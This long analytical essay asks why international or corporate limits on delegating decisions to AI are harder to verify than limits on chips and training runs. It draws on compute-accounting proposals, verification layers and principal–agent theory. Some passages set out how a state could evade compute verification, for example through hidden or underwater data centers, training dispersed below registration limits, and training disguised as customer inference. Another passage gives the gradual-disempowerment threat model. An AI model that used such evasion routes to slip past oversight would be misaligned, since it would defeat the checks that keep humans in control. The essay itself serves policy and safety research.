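# Why the delegation of decisions to AI is harder to verify than chips and training runs

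## What a limit on delegation to AI would restrict, and what it means to verify one

A limit on delegation to AI is a rule that requires people to make certain decisions themselves. States could agree on one for the use of weapons, and companies could agree on one for hiring or lending. An organization under such a rule may still own chips, train models and ask them anything, as long as people decide the matters the rule names. Verification is any process by which one party checks whether another complies with an agreed rule. Researchers have worked out in some detail how verification could work for limits on AI chips and on the training of large models. For limits on delegation, political promises have come before comparable work on verification.

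### The promises so far

On November 19, 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "SI", for "super intelligence". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the promise: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

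These are different rules. Choosing one truck as a target is a military decision but hardly a major operation. A general who orders a launch is involved in it, even if software picked the day, the targets and the weapons. The wording about decisions "that SI makes" describes the AI as deciding while a person is nearby, so it more or less accepts the delegation that the rule is meant to limit.

The Chinese account is vaguer still. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The article does not mention military decisions. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes Bessent's spoken account of the agreement but no written text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026)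 points out that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. The politics did not favor an inspectorate either, since Trump was rejecting global AI regulation that same week, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

If American officials wanted to know whether a Chinese command was keeping a promise to limit delegation to AI, they could ask. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). But such a channel carries only each side's account of itself, so it would not show the Americans whether the officer who approved a target list had weighed it or merely passed it on. Chinese officials would have the same problem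 checking an American command.

The two sides might not be looking for the same thing. China tends to call a weapon autonomous only if, once launched, it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. Breaking Defense observed that this definition leaves out nearly everything a military might want to build. If Chinese negotiators read Bessent's "autonomous" that way, any system with an off switch would comply.

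An earlier pledge was narrower. In November 2024, Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, agreed in Lima that neither country would turn over control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House account in Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The decision this pledge covers is clear, but a year later a commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) urged Trump and Xi to have their governments work out the details of implementation and verification. In May 2026, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, experts still had to work out what the pledge would mean in concrete terms.

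### Why anyone would want such a limit

The military motive is the easiest to state. CNAS presents talks on military AI as a way to prevent accidents and keep relations between two nuclear powers stable. People can support those goals without having any view on how AI will change society.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a much broader motive for limiting delegation. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because nothing in them runs without human work and judgment. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep those people at least somewhat content. As AI takes over the work and judgment, people are needed less, and their votes and purchases lose influence too. This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Each handover is useful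 where it occurs, because the software is faster, never tires and may well choose better. Competition also makes it hard to hold back alone. A firm that insists on strict human oversight falls behind rivals that do not, and a state that relies on people for defense or economic planning falls behind one that gives AI more power.

Kulveit and colleagues think that this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and plausibly in extinction. They support this very large claim more with mechanisms and historical analogy than with measurement. For example, they note that states that live on oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens. But the case for an agreed limit requires only their more modest argument that if delegation benefits each party separately, parties that would all prefer to go slower cannot do so one at a time. They would have to slow down together, and each would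 want to know that the others were doing it.

A made-up example shows how much depends on that knowledge. Suppose two rival states get 2 each if people keep making the decisions in both, and 1 each if both delegate. If only one delegates, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without an agreement both will delegate, since each gets more by delegating whatever the other does. Now suppose they both promise not to delegate, but each may do so as soon as it catches the other cheating. A state that cheats gets 3 if it goes undetected and 1 if it is caught. If the probability of detection is *p*, it gets 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*, on average. This is less than the 2 it would get by complying only if *p* is greater than one half. Other payoffs would change the threshold, but the example shows why verification can work without being perfect, and why a promise that nobody can check restrains only states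 that would have kept it anyway.

### What counts as delegation

Delegation here means an arrangement in which an AI system's output determines what is done, regardless of who formally signs off. In ride-hailing, for example, software assigns and sequences drivers' tasks, and no manager decides which driver should collect which passenger. The example comes from *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how AI agents should hand tasks to one another and to people. The paper's own definition of delegation is more demanding and includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and boundaries.

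That suits an engineer who wants to build a good handover better than it suits an inspector, because an organization can hand over its decisions without transferring anything on paper. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who "ostensibly make the decisions" while they turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. These politicians keep the right to decide, but whether they have delegated depends on what they do with the advice, which determines whether they also have effective control over what is decided.

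Delegation can also be partial. A ministry might let software settle small claims and have officials decide the large ones, or have officials decide every claim but follow the software's recommendation in 19 cases out of 20. A usable limit would have to specify which decisions it covers and how much human involvement is enough, but Bessent's remarks include neither.

*Training* creates or improves a model, and a *training run* is the long computation that does it. *Inference* is running a finished model to produce outputs. Engineers measure a language model's input and output in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of one. They count calculations in floating-point operations, or *FLOP*, each a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. *Compute* covers both the chips and the calculations done on them.

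Training a very large model takes far more computation than using a finished one to produce a recommendation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would keep ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second, running at full capacity for nearly four months. By the usual rule of thumb, inference takes about two FLOP per token for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads a 50,000-token file and writes 10,000 tokens of analysis and recommendation therefore uses about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, or twelve seconds of one chip's peak capacity. At that rate, two chips could supply an office with ten thousand such recommendations a day. Real systems fall well short of peak capacity, so about twenty chips is a more realistic estimate.

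### Who checks whom

In any verification scheme, the *Prover* is the party showing its compliance and the *Verifier* is the party checking it. Under a mutual agreement, each state takes both roles. Activity is *declared* if the Prover has reported it to the Verifier, and *undeclared* if not. Because a declaration may be false or incomplete, the Verifier must both test what the Prover has reported and look for what it has left out.

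*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines the verifiability of an agreement as the extent to which the states in it can determine whether the others are complying. Tomašev and colleagues use the word differently, for how easily one can validate the result of a task. A mathematical proof can be verifiable in their sense even if nobody knows whether a person or a machine chose to publish it. Harack and colleagues are fairly hopeful about data centers. They think that, with serious effort, states could within a few years verify rules on the AI that data centers develop and deploy. One such scheme would combine narrow-purpose verification hardware, installed on site, with a jointly trusted data center that runs checks without exposing secrets. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices with AI in sensitive domains such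 as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

Their optimism concerns what computers do. Whether it also applies to the decisions people delegate to computers depends on which of two kinds of limit is meant.

A state can breach a limit on what AI may decide without breaching a limit on which AI systems may exist, and vice versa. A limit on which systems may exist restricts making or holding them. If a treaty forbade training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a state that completed such a run would be in breach at once, even if it never used the model. A limit on what AI may decide restricts how an organization uses a system's outputs. A ministry could breach it with an old, small, lawful and fully declared model by letting the model settle matters that the rule reserves for people.

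A cap on the number of copies of a model that run at once is a rule on deployment, and it restricts use by restricting computation. A Verifier who confirmed that only a thousand copies were running would not learn from this what anyone did with the answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper that sets out six layers of verification, covers rules of this sort, on models, data and code and on large-scale compute.

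### The argument that delegation escapes the count

Put together, these distinctions suggest an argument for pessimism about delegation limits. It has four premises.

1. Verification by counting works when a forbidden activity needs an input that is physical, countable and concentrated in few places.
2. Delegation needs only small amounts of ordinary inference.
3. The same output can serve as advice or as a decision.
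4. What separates advice from a decision lies in the organization, outside the computation.

Therefore, the methods used for chips and training runs do not show who decides.

If the same output can be either advice or a decision, and the difference lies outside the computation, then inspecting the computation alone cannot reveal which it is, however thorough the inspection. A Verifier might still hope to find out indirectly, by counting chips. If delegation took vast amounts of computing, a state without that much computing could not be delegating much. The premises about physical inputs and small amounts of inference are meant to rule out this method. For them to do so, "works when" has to mean something closer to "works only when", because otherwise it would not follow that counting fails where the input is small and ordinary.

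The conclusion also applies only to methods built for chips and training runs. Interviews, internal documents, military exercises and informants might still show who decides, and the four premises don't rule that out.

All four claims are in dispute. Chip counts also have gaps, since states can smuggle hardware and hide buildings, and auditors routinely check things that have no physical input to count. The twelve-second recommendation involved only one model reading one file. Teams of AI agents that search, draft and check one another's work use far more tokens, so an organization's total token use might reveal that it had automated most of its decisions. The claim that advice and decisions can look identical doesn't cover every case, because engineers sometimes connect a model directly to a payment system or a weapon with no person in between, and an inspector can examine that connection.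 The claim that the difference lies outside the computation meets a similar objection, because people who work through software leave records in it, such as the time they spent on a page, the drafts they changed and the recommendations they refused. The disagreement is over how much of this evidence a Prover could stage.

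## Why chips and training runs can be counted

The first premise is that a ban can be verified when the banned activity needs an input that is physical, countable and concentrated in a few places. The usual example is training a very large model, which requires data, algorithms and compute. Of these, an inspector can physically examine only compute, because each chip is in one place at a time. Anyone who has a dataset or a finished model can easily copy it.

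### What makes compute checkable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make compute useful for governing AI. One is that it is detectable. Large-scale training often needs thousands of specialized chips clustered in a large data center that draws a lot of power, so a Verifier can search for sites that the Prover has not declared. Another is that it is excludable, which means that suppliers can withhold it, whereas nobody can take back a model that has leaked. If a state refuses inspections, chip-making countries can stop selling chips to it.

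Compute is also quantifiable, so an agreement can set a numerical limit and a Verifier can compare the Prover's total with it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's usage to US export officials twice a year. It calculates usage by multiplying the chip's peak speed, the share of that peak it achieves (its *utilization*), the seconds it runs and the number of chips. Finally, a few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a Verifier can start counting chips at the factory, before they are dispersed.

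Sastry and colleagues expect that small-scale uses of compute that pose major risks, such as specialized AI for military use, will need approaches that don't rely on these properties.

### How big a large training run is

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP and a state wants to carry one out anyway. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second and a utilization of 40% delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run then takes

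10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. The state could use 29,000 chips for 100 days, or about 8,000 chips for a year.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, prices the H100, an Nvidia AI chip with about this peak speed, at $25,000, and roughly doubles that to cover servers and networking. At that price, 29,000 chips cost about $1.5 billion. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts around the clock for more than three months, or nearly a million kilowatt-hours a day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the training of BLOOM, an older language model, at about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day.

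To hide all this, the state would have to keep the chip order, the building, the grid connection and the heat from attracting attention, and keep everyone who worked on them quiet. The office in the earlier example got ten thousand recommendations a day from a model that needed about twenty chips, which would fit in three servers.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

A verifier can check for forbidden training runs without catching one in progress. In compute accounting, it confirms that declared, permitted work uses up all existing chip time, leaving none for violations. Much of the design comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023).

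Counting begins with a registry of who owns each chip. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Monitors could count the output of these plants, follow the chips through packaging and record an owner for each serial number. If a batch disappeared on the way, the last holder would have to account for it. Without a registry, every later step would cover only the chips that the party being inspected chose to disclose.

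Next, the Prover declares what the chips did. For a training run, it keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's *weights*, or parameters. To tie the transcript to particular chips, Shavit proposes that each chip's built-in software occasionally take a snapshot of the weights in its memory and record a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that in practice only those weights could produce. The snapshots have to be taken at random times, because a Prover that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. When inspectors find the hash, the Prover has to show them matching weights and a transcript showing where those weights came from.

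The transcript might be forged, but repeating the whole run to check it would take as much computation as the run itself. The Verifier therefore picks a few stretches between neighboring checkpoints, reruns only those, and checks that each one ends close to the next checkpoint in the transcript. Both sides would do this on a *trusted cluster*, a set of chips that they have both secured and cut off from outside networks. This lets the Verifier learn whether the transcript passes this check without seeing the data or the model.

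Shavit adapted this method from an existing technique, proof-of-learning, which researchers have since fooled. Making a version dependable enough for verification was still an open problem when Shavit wrote. Some tricks are easy to block, though. A Prover might present one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Requiring every run to start from random weights that the Verifier can regenerate would prevent this.

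Inspectors also need to visit some of the chips, to read the hashes and look for tampering. If a share *f* of the chips took part in a violation and inspectors pick *n* chips at random, each pick misses with probability 1 − *f*. The probability of finding at least one violating chip is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* at 1% and *n* at 300, this probability is about 95%. In the example, 29,000 chips would be 1% of a national stock of 2.9 million. A state with only 100,000 chips would have to commit 29% of them, so nine inspections would give the same 95%.

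Under the formula, every violating chip carries evidence. In Shavit's scheme, a chip does so only if it took a snapshot during the violation. If chips took one snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of them would take at least one within thirty days, and the probability of detection with 300 inspections would fall only from 95% to 94%. The timing of the snapshots matters more, because a snapshot from before the run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the Prover could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises reliable detection only for runs of at least twice the limit.

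Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With ten million chips in the world, a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked a thousand chips a year, the system would need 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

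Re-running shows that declared work took place, but the Prover may have done other work as well. The last step is therefore to compare the chip-hours that the declared work needed with the chip-hours that were available. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out three ways to do this:

- The Verifier assumes that the declared work ran about as efficiently as such work can, and treats any further chip-hours as unexplained.
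- It estimates the total number of operations from physical measurements such as power draw, and checks whether the declared work explains them.
- It compares each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

None of these is exact. Utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, and there is no simple way to turn a power reading into a number of operations.

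Even a small error in the Verifier's estimate can leave room for a lot of computation. A Prover with 100,000 chips must account for 10 million chip-days every hundred days. If the estimate could be off by 3%, 300,000 chip-days might go unnoticed, enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 29% of the total and be hard to miss. But at the office's rate of five hundred recommendations per chip per day, the same 3% would cover 150 million recommendations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts this limit. It covers the use of thousands of chips over several months and warns that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error.

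### Four subgoals and six layers

Compute accounting is one part of a larger scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which divides the Verifier's job into four subgoals:

- **1A:** The declared work is what the Prover says it was.
- **1B:** The declared work follows the rules.
- **2A:** Known data centers did no other large-scale work.
- **2B:** There are no hidden data centers, and no large scattered collections of chips that could serve the same purpose.

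A Prover has to defeat only one of these checks, so the whole scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal.

The paper then describes six layers of verification. Each is a set of methods that could in principle meet all four subgoals, so if one layer fails, the others could still meet them.

| Layer | What the Verifier relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Attackers have often broken such features, and insecure chips might need replacing |
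| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices, together with sampled re-running | Estimates are imprecise, and the analysis probably needs trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
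| Interviews | Employees give inconsistent accounts or reveal something by accident | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

According to the paper, engineers still have to build or stress-test many of the technologies involved. These include suitable network taps, tamper-proof server cases, trusted clusters, software that can show from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared work, and tests that expose faked transcripts. Until they make substantial progress on such problems, a Prover could probably get around the three technical layers.

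Progress since the paper came out in July 2025 has been partial. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would use network taps to record a cluster's traffic for later checking. The design is still schematic. It addresses subgoals 1A and 2A but not undeclared compute.

States could set up the three layers that rely on people much sooner. Large AI projects have involved hundreds of employees, any of whom might disclose what they know. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. Employees will become a weaker check as AI takes over more of the engineering. So far, no state has tested a working system against another, so the claim that counting works currently rests on a plausible design and some familiar methods of inspection and intelligence.

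### Training thresholds in law

Lawmakers already use training compute as a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, as the European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out. Providers of such models must test them for safety. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated this October). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

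The Commission can also change the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update because tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP, but that the Commission had not committed to one (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to Rahman's summary, the law requires developers above that threshold to be transparent about their models and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million.

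These laws show that a developer can measure its own training compute well enough for legal duties to depend on the result. They provide much less evidence about whether one state could detect another's false claims, because none of them sets up a chip registry or has inspectors rerun parts of a training run.

### Hidden sites and rented chips

Sources differ on whether a state could hide a large data center. Rahman thinks it could not, because satellites and power-grid monitoring would reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a data center that was underwater, or otherwise well hidden and tightly guarded, would be hard to find with satellite images and inspections of suspect sites. But hiding one would carry risks. Few companies have experience with underwater data centers, and a state that hired one would have to trust its staff to keep the secret. The site would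 also need tens of thousands of chips, and a good registry would show that they were missing.

Chips that left the factory before any registry existed are a harder problem. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them. Because of these chips and ordinary consumer hardware, a Verifier can expect to detect only training runs above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements through hardware, covers only specialized AI chips. It leaves open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used to violate an agreement.

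A developer that can rent computing power may not need to hide any buildings. It could split its work among several cloud providers so that no single provider sees the total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that providers would probably have to share information about their customers.

### Training spread over thousands of small sites

Developers could also train a model without a large cluster. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange data over very fast connections, so developers put them in one place. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites compress and average their changes, so an ordinary internet connection between sites can be enough.

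Rahman modeled a developer who uses this method to avoid the strictest registration rule in the literature, which Scher and colleagues (2025) proposed for any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s. The developer keeps every site at or below that limit, connects the sites at 100 megabits a second and has about two years. The hardware costs $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. Rahman concludes that developers could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold without operating any cluster large enough to require registration.

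The result is less alarming for the largest runs. A site with sixteen chips has little memory, so the developer must train a smaller model for much longer than is efficient. After Rahman adjusts for this, the 10^26 FLOP run produces a model only about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The simulation also goes far beyond what anyone has tried. Rahman set its main efficiency factors from experiments with at most sixteen copies of a model, and the largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The case that developers could evade a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP by dispersing their chips is therefore much stronger than the case that they could secretly train a rival to the largest models.

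Dispersal also uses more chips, which makes a registry more useful. The 10^26 run needs 4,706 sites with sixteen H100s each, or about 75,000 chips, compared with 29,000 in the single data center. Rahman doubts that limiting internet speeds or monitoring traffic would help much, but thinks that a chip registry combined with whistleblower programs, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could make such runs detectable again. If that is right, the premise that chips and training runs can be counted should rest less on where the chips are and more on how few firms make them.

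A registration limit of sixteen H100s would apply even to the office if its twenty chips were H100s in one cluster. The office could avoid registration by moving five of them to another building.

### When training consists largely of inference

Reinforcement learning poses a different problem, because a cluster training a model this way spends much of its time doing the same kind of work as one answering customers. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computation.

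A treaty would have to specify whether these attempts count toward a training limit. If they did, a Prover could pass them off as customer service. Workload classification, which tries to tell training from inference by measurements such as power draw, is too coarse to meet any of the four subgoals in full, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Reinforcement learning also weakens one of Shavit's safeguards against forged transcripts. Shavit suggests that the Prover record a hash of its training data at the start of a run, so that it cannot invent a transcript afterward. But in reinforcement learning the model produces much of the data during the run, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the safeguard to cover this.

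A Verifier would still know from the chip count that 29,000 chips had been busy for 100 days, but not whether their outputs had gone to customers or been used to train the model. Delegation poses a similar problem, because the computation is the same whether or not an official adopts the model's recommendation. But training changes the weights, so a later snapshot could expose a model that no declared run explains. A snapshot would not reveal that an official had adopted a recommendation, because doing so leaves the weights unchanged.

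## When an AI output is advice and when it is a decision

The third premise in the argument for pessimism is that the same output can be advice in one place and a decision in another. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan application, and four bank offices receive exactly the same text of this recommendation.

- In the *automatic office*, software sends the applicant a refusal at once.
- In the *clerk's office*, a clerk signs the refusal, as the clerk signs everything the model recommends.
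- In the *officer's office*, a loan officer studies the file, weighs the recommendation and agrees with it.
- In the *late reader's office*, an officer studies the file, sends a refusal, and only then opens the recommendation.

The applicant gets the same letter from all four offices, and the model does the same computation in each, so even a perfect record of that computation would be identical across the offices. Yet the model made the decision in the automatic office and the clerk's office, while a person made it in the other two. An inspector could identify the automatic office from the direct link between the model and the mailing system, and a log might show that the late reader opened the recommendation late. The clerk and the loan officer are harder to tell apart, because both open a file and press a button.

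### Formal and real authority

Economists studied this problem long before language models existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over a company's board. Top executives may dominate the board, and they often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Information separates the two kinds of authority. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

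In their model, a principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate) face several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. Some projects are so bad that neither party would pick one blindly. If the principal is informed, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favorite and she approves it, because she expects it to be better than doing nothing. The agent therefore has real authority with probability

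(1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose the principal is a bank's reviewers, who formally decide every loan file that goes out, and the agent is a lending model. The reviewers study 5% of files closely enough to form their own view, so *E* is 0.05. If the model has a usable recommendation for 98% of files, it has real authority over 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93% of them. In an office that handles 10,000 files a day, the reviewers settle 500, the model settles 9,310, and 190 wait because neither has a view.

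The theory also explains why reviewers might study so little. Let *B* be what the principal gains from her favorite project, and α the fraction of *B* that she gains, on average, from the agent's favorite. If studying costs her *g*(*E*), her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

She studies up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it gains her:

(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*).

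The left side shrinks as the agent becomes better informed or its aims move closer to hers. With *e* at 0.98 and α at 0.9, it is 0.118*B*. If both rise to 0.99, it falls to about 0.02*B*. If the effort of a little more study rises in proportion to the share of files already studied, a reviewer who studied 5% of files will now study less than 1%. Real authority moves to the software without anyone changing a rule, because the software has improved and checking it is less worth the time.

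Other parts of the theory fit AI less well. Aghion and Tirole's agent is a person who puts more effort into finding good projects when the superior interferes less, and much of their paper is about whether that extra initiative is worth the loss of control. A lending model performs the same whether or not somebody checks its work. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economics of principals and agents to AI systems that plan and act for their users. Kolt warns that monitoring might not work on systems that operate at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, both features make it harder for the principal to become informed.

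### What shifts real authority

Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions under which subordinates gain real authority while the superior keeps all the formal authority. One is overload, where a superior with many subordinates must divide her attention and so learns less about each one's work. They show that a well-run firm will even overload its managers on purpose, because subordinates have more reason to show initiative when their manager is too busy to interfere. A bank that uses AI has a simpler reason to overload its reviewers, which is to save on salaries.

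Urgency has a similar effect. When a project loses value with every day of delay, the superior investigates briefly or, if she trusts the subordinate enough, not at all. She also has less reason to check a proposal from a subordinate who earns more when the firm profits, because that subordinate is more likely to find a good project. Similarly, a reviewer might check a lending model's output less closely if the model has a long record of accurate predictions.

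Adding superiors can backfire. If several partners share the profit from a project, each may leave the checking to the others, although under some assumptions about costs, having more partners still leads to more checking overall. Superiors with conflicting aims may veto more, or the subordinate may play them off against each other. A rule that two officers must sign every refusal could therefore increase or reduce scrutiny.

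Finally, a superior may build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. In less important ones, she lets a decision pass even though she sees that she would have preferred a different one. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, in which the superior approves because she doesn't know of a better option.

An inspector could observe some of these conditions, such as the number of files per reviewer and the time allowed for each. If a reviewer has forty seconds per file, the model probably makes most of the decisions in practice. But these figures would not show whether the reviewer or the model decided a particular file.

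### Two conditions for deciding

Whether a person decided a particular file depends on what would have happened if things had been different. A person decides a matter if two conditions hold:

1. If the person had judged differently, the outcome would have been different.
2. If there had been a good reason to judge differently, the person would probably have noticed it.

| Office | Could a different human judgment have changed the outcome? | Would the person have noticed a reason to judge differently? | Who decides |
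|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | No | No | The model |
| Clerk's | Yes, by not signing | No | The model |
| Officer's | Yes | Yes | The officer |
| Late reader's | Yes | Yes | The officer |

The first condition requires formal authority and the practical ability to use it. That condition alone would make the clerk the decider, since nothing goes out without the clerk's signature. The second condition adds the information that gives a person real authority.

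The word "probably" makes the second condition a matter of degree. An officer who spends a minute on each file might notice a missing payslip but not an inflated one. A rule based on this definition would have to specify which mistakes the person should be able to catch, and how reliably.

### Powerful and powerless rubber stamps

Suppose an office's records show that its reviewer approved every one of a model's last ten thousand recommendations. The reviewer may be a *powerless rubber stamp*, who would have approved anything, or a *powerful rubber stamp*, who would have refused a bad recommendation but never received one because the model tailors its recommendations to what the reviewer would accept. In the second case, the reviewer's standards shape every outcome.

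Aghion and Tirole suggest that real authority could be measured by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They note that the count would need correcting, because subordinates don't propose projects they know will not go through. A lending model trained on its reviewer's past decisions can also make few recommendations that the reviewer would reject, without anticipating the reviewer's reaction.

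A few overruled recommendations in the record would not show whether the model is advising or deciding, either. In a simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model, α is also the probability that both parties prefer the same project, so the principal overrules the agent in a share *Ee*(1 − α) of cases. With *e* still at 0.98, a reviewer who studies 5% of files and disagrees with 10% of the recommendations in them overrules the model in 0.49% of all cases, and so does a reviewer who studies every file and disagrees with 0.5% of the recommendations. The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that the reviewer does not follow, is therefore the same in both offices, although the model has real authority over 93% of the files in the first and none in the second.

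To tell these reviewers apart, an inspector would need to know how each would respond to a bad recommendation. If the model rarely makes one, ordinary records will contain few examples. Studies of people approving software's recommendations do give some idea of what to expect.

A powerful rubber stamp can become a powerless one. A reviewer who has read ten thousand sound recommendations has good reason to stop reading, the same reason that the share of files studied fell from 5% to under 1%. Once the reviewer stops, they no longer meet the second condition, but their approvals look the same as before.

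### Shortlists and summaries

Software can also influence a decision before any person considers it. Suppose two hundred people apply for a job, a model shortlists five, and a manager interviews the five and hires one. The model decided to reject the other 195 applicants, because the manager never saw their applications and so the manager's judgment could not have changed the outcome for them. The definition therefore has to apply to each applicant's outcome separately, not to the hiring as a whole.

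Summaries are harder to classify. An officer who reads the model's summary of a loan file can still refuse the recommendation, so the first condition holds. Whether the second holds depends on what the summary includes. If it leaves out that the applicant has repaid an old debt, even a diligent officer may see no reason to disagree.

In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, a pseudonymous developer of AI tools for the UK government, describes working under a legal instruction not to delegate decision-making to AI. When the government consults the public on a policy, officials must sort the responses, which can be very numerous, into themes. There can be several reasonable ways to sort them, and the one officials use affects which policies later seem sensible. Benjosaur argues that if a model does the sorting, it takes over part of the final decision, even if a person still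 makes the last choice.

benjosaur concedes that a different policy would not by itself show that people had lost control, because two teams of civil servants might also sort the responses differently and reach different conclusions. The stronger claim is that involving AI would shift the whole distribution of outcomes. But a government usually makes a given policy only once, so an inspector would see a single outcome and could not tell from it whether the distribution had shifted.

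Ministers have always worked from summaries that other people wrote, so a minister who relies on a model's summary gives up no more of the decision than before. But a limit on delegation to AI is meant to keep decisions with people, and when a model replaces the clerks who wrote the summaries, some of the judgment passes from people to software. An inspector who interviewed only the minister would miss this change, because the minister's own routine may stay the same.

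### Standing instructions

Suppose a manager writes a rule to refuse any applicant whose debts exceed half a year's income, and software applies it to a thousand applicants overnight. It would be odd to say that the software decided, even though nobody looked at the files and so nobody could have noticed a reason to treat one applicant differently.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes between applying a rule and making a decision in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and its system only applies the rule. But if a rental platform's system analyzes an applicant's past rentals, landlord ratings and payment behavior to judge how risky the applicant is, the system is making a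 decision.

The two-condition definition needs a small extension to cover this. People decide through a standing instruction if they could have worked out its result from the instruction and the facts of the case. The manager with the debt rule could have done so, and could consider the reasons for and against the rule when writing it. "Refuse anyone who seems unreliable" doesn't meet this condition, because the manager can't tell in advance whom the model will classify as unreliable.

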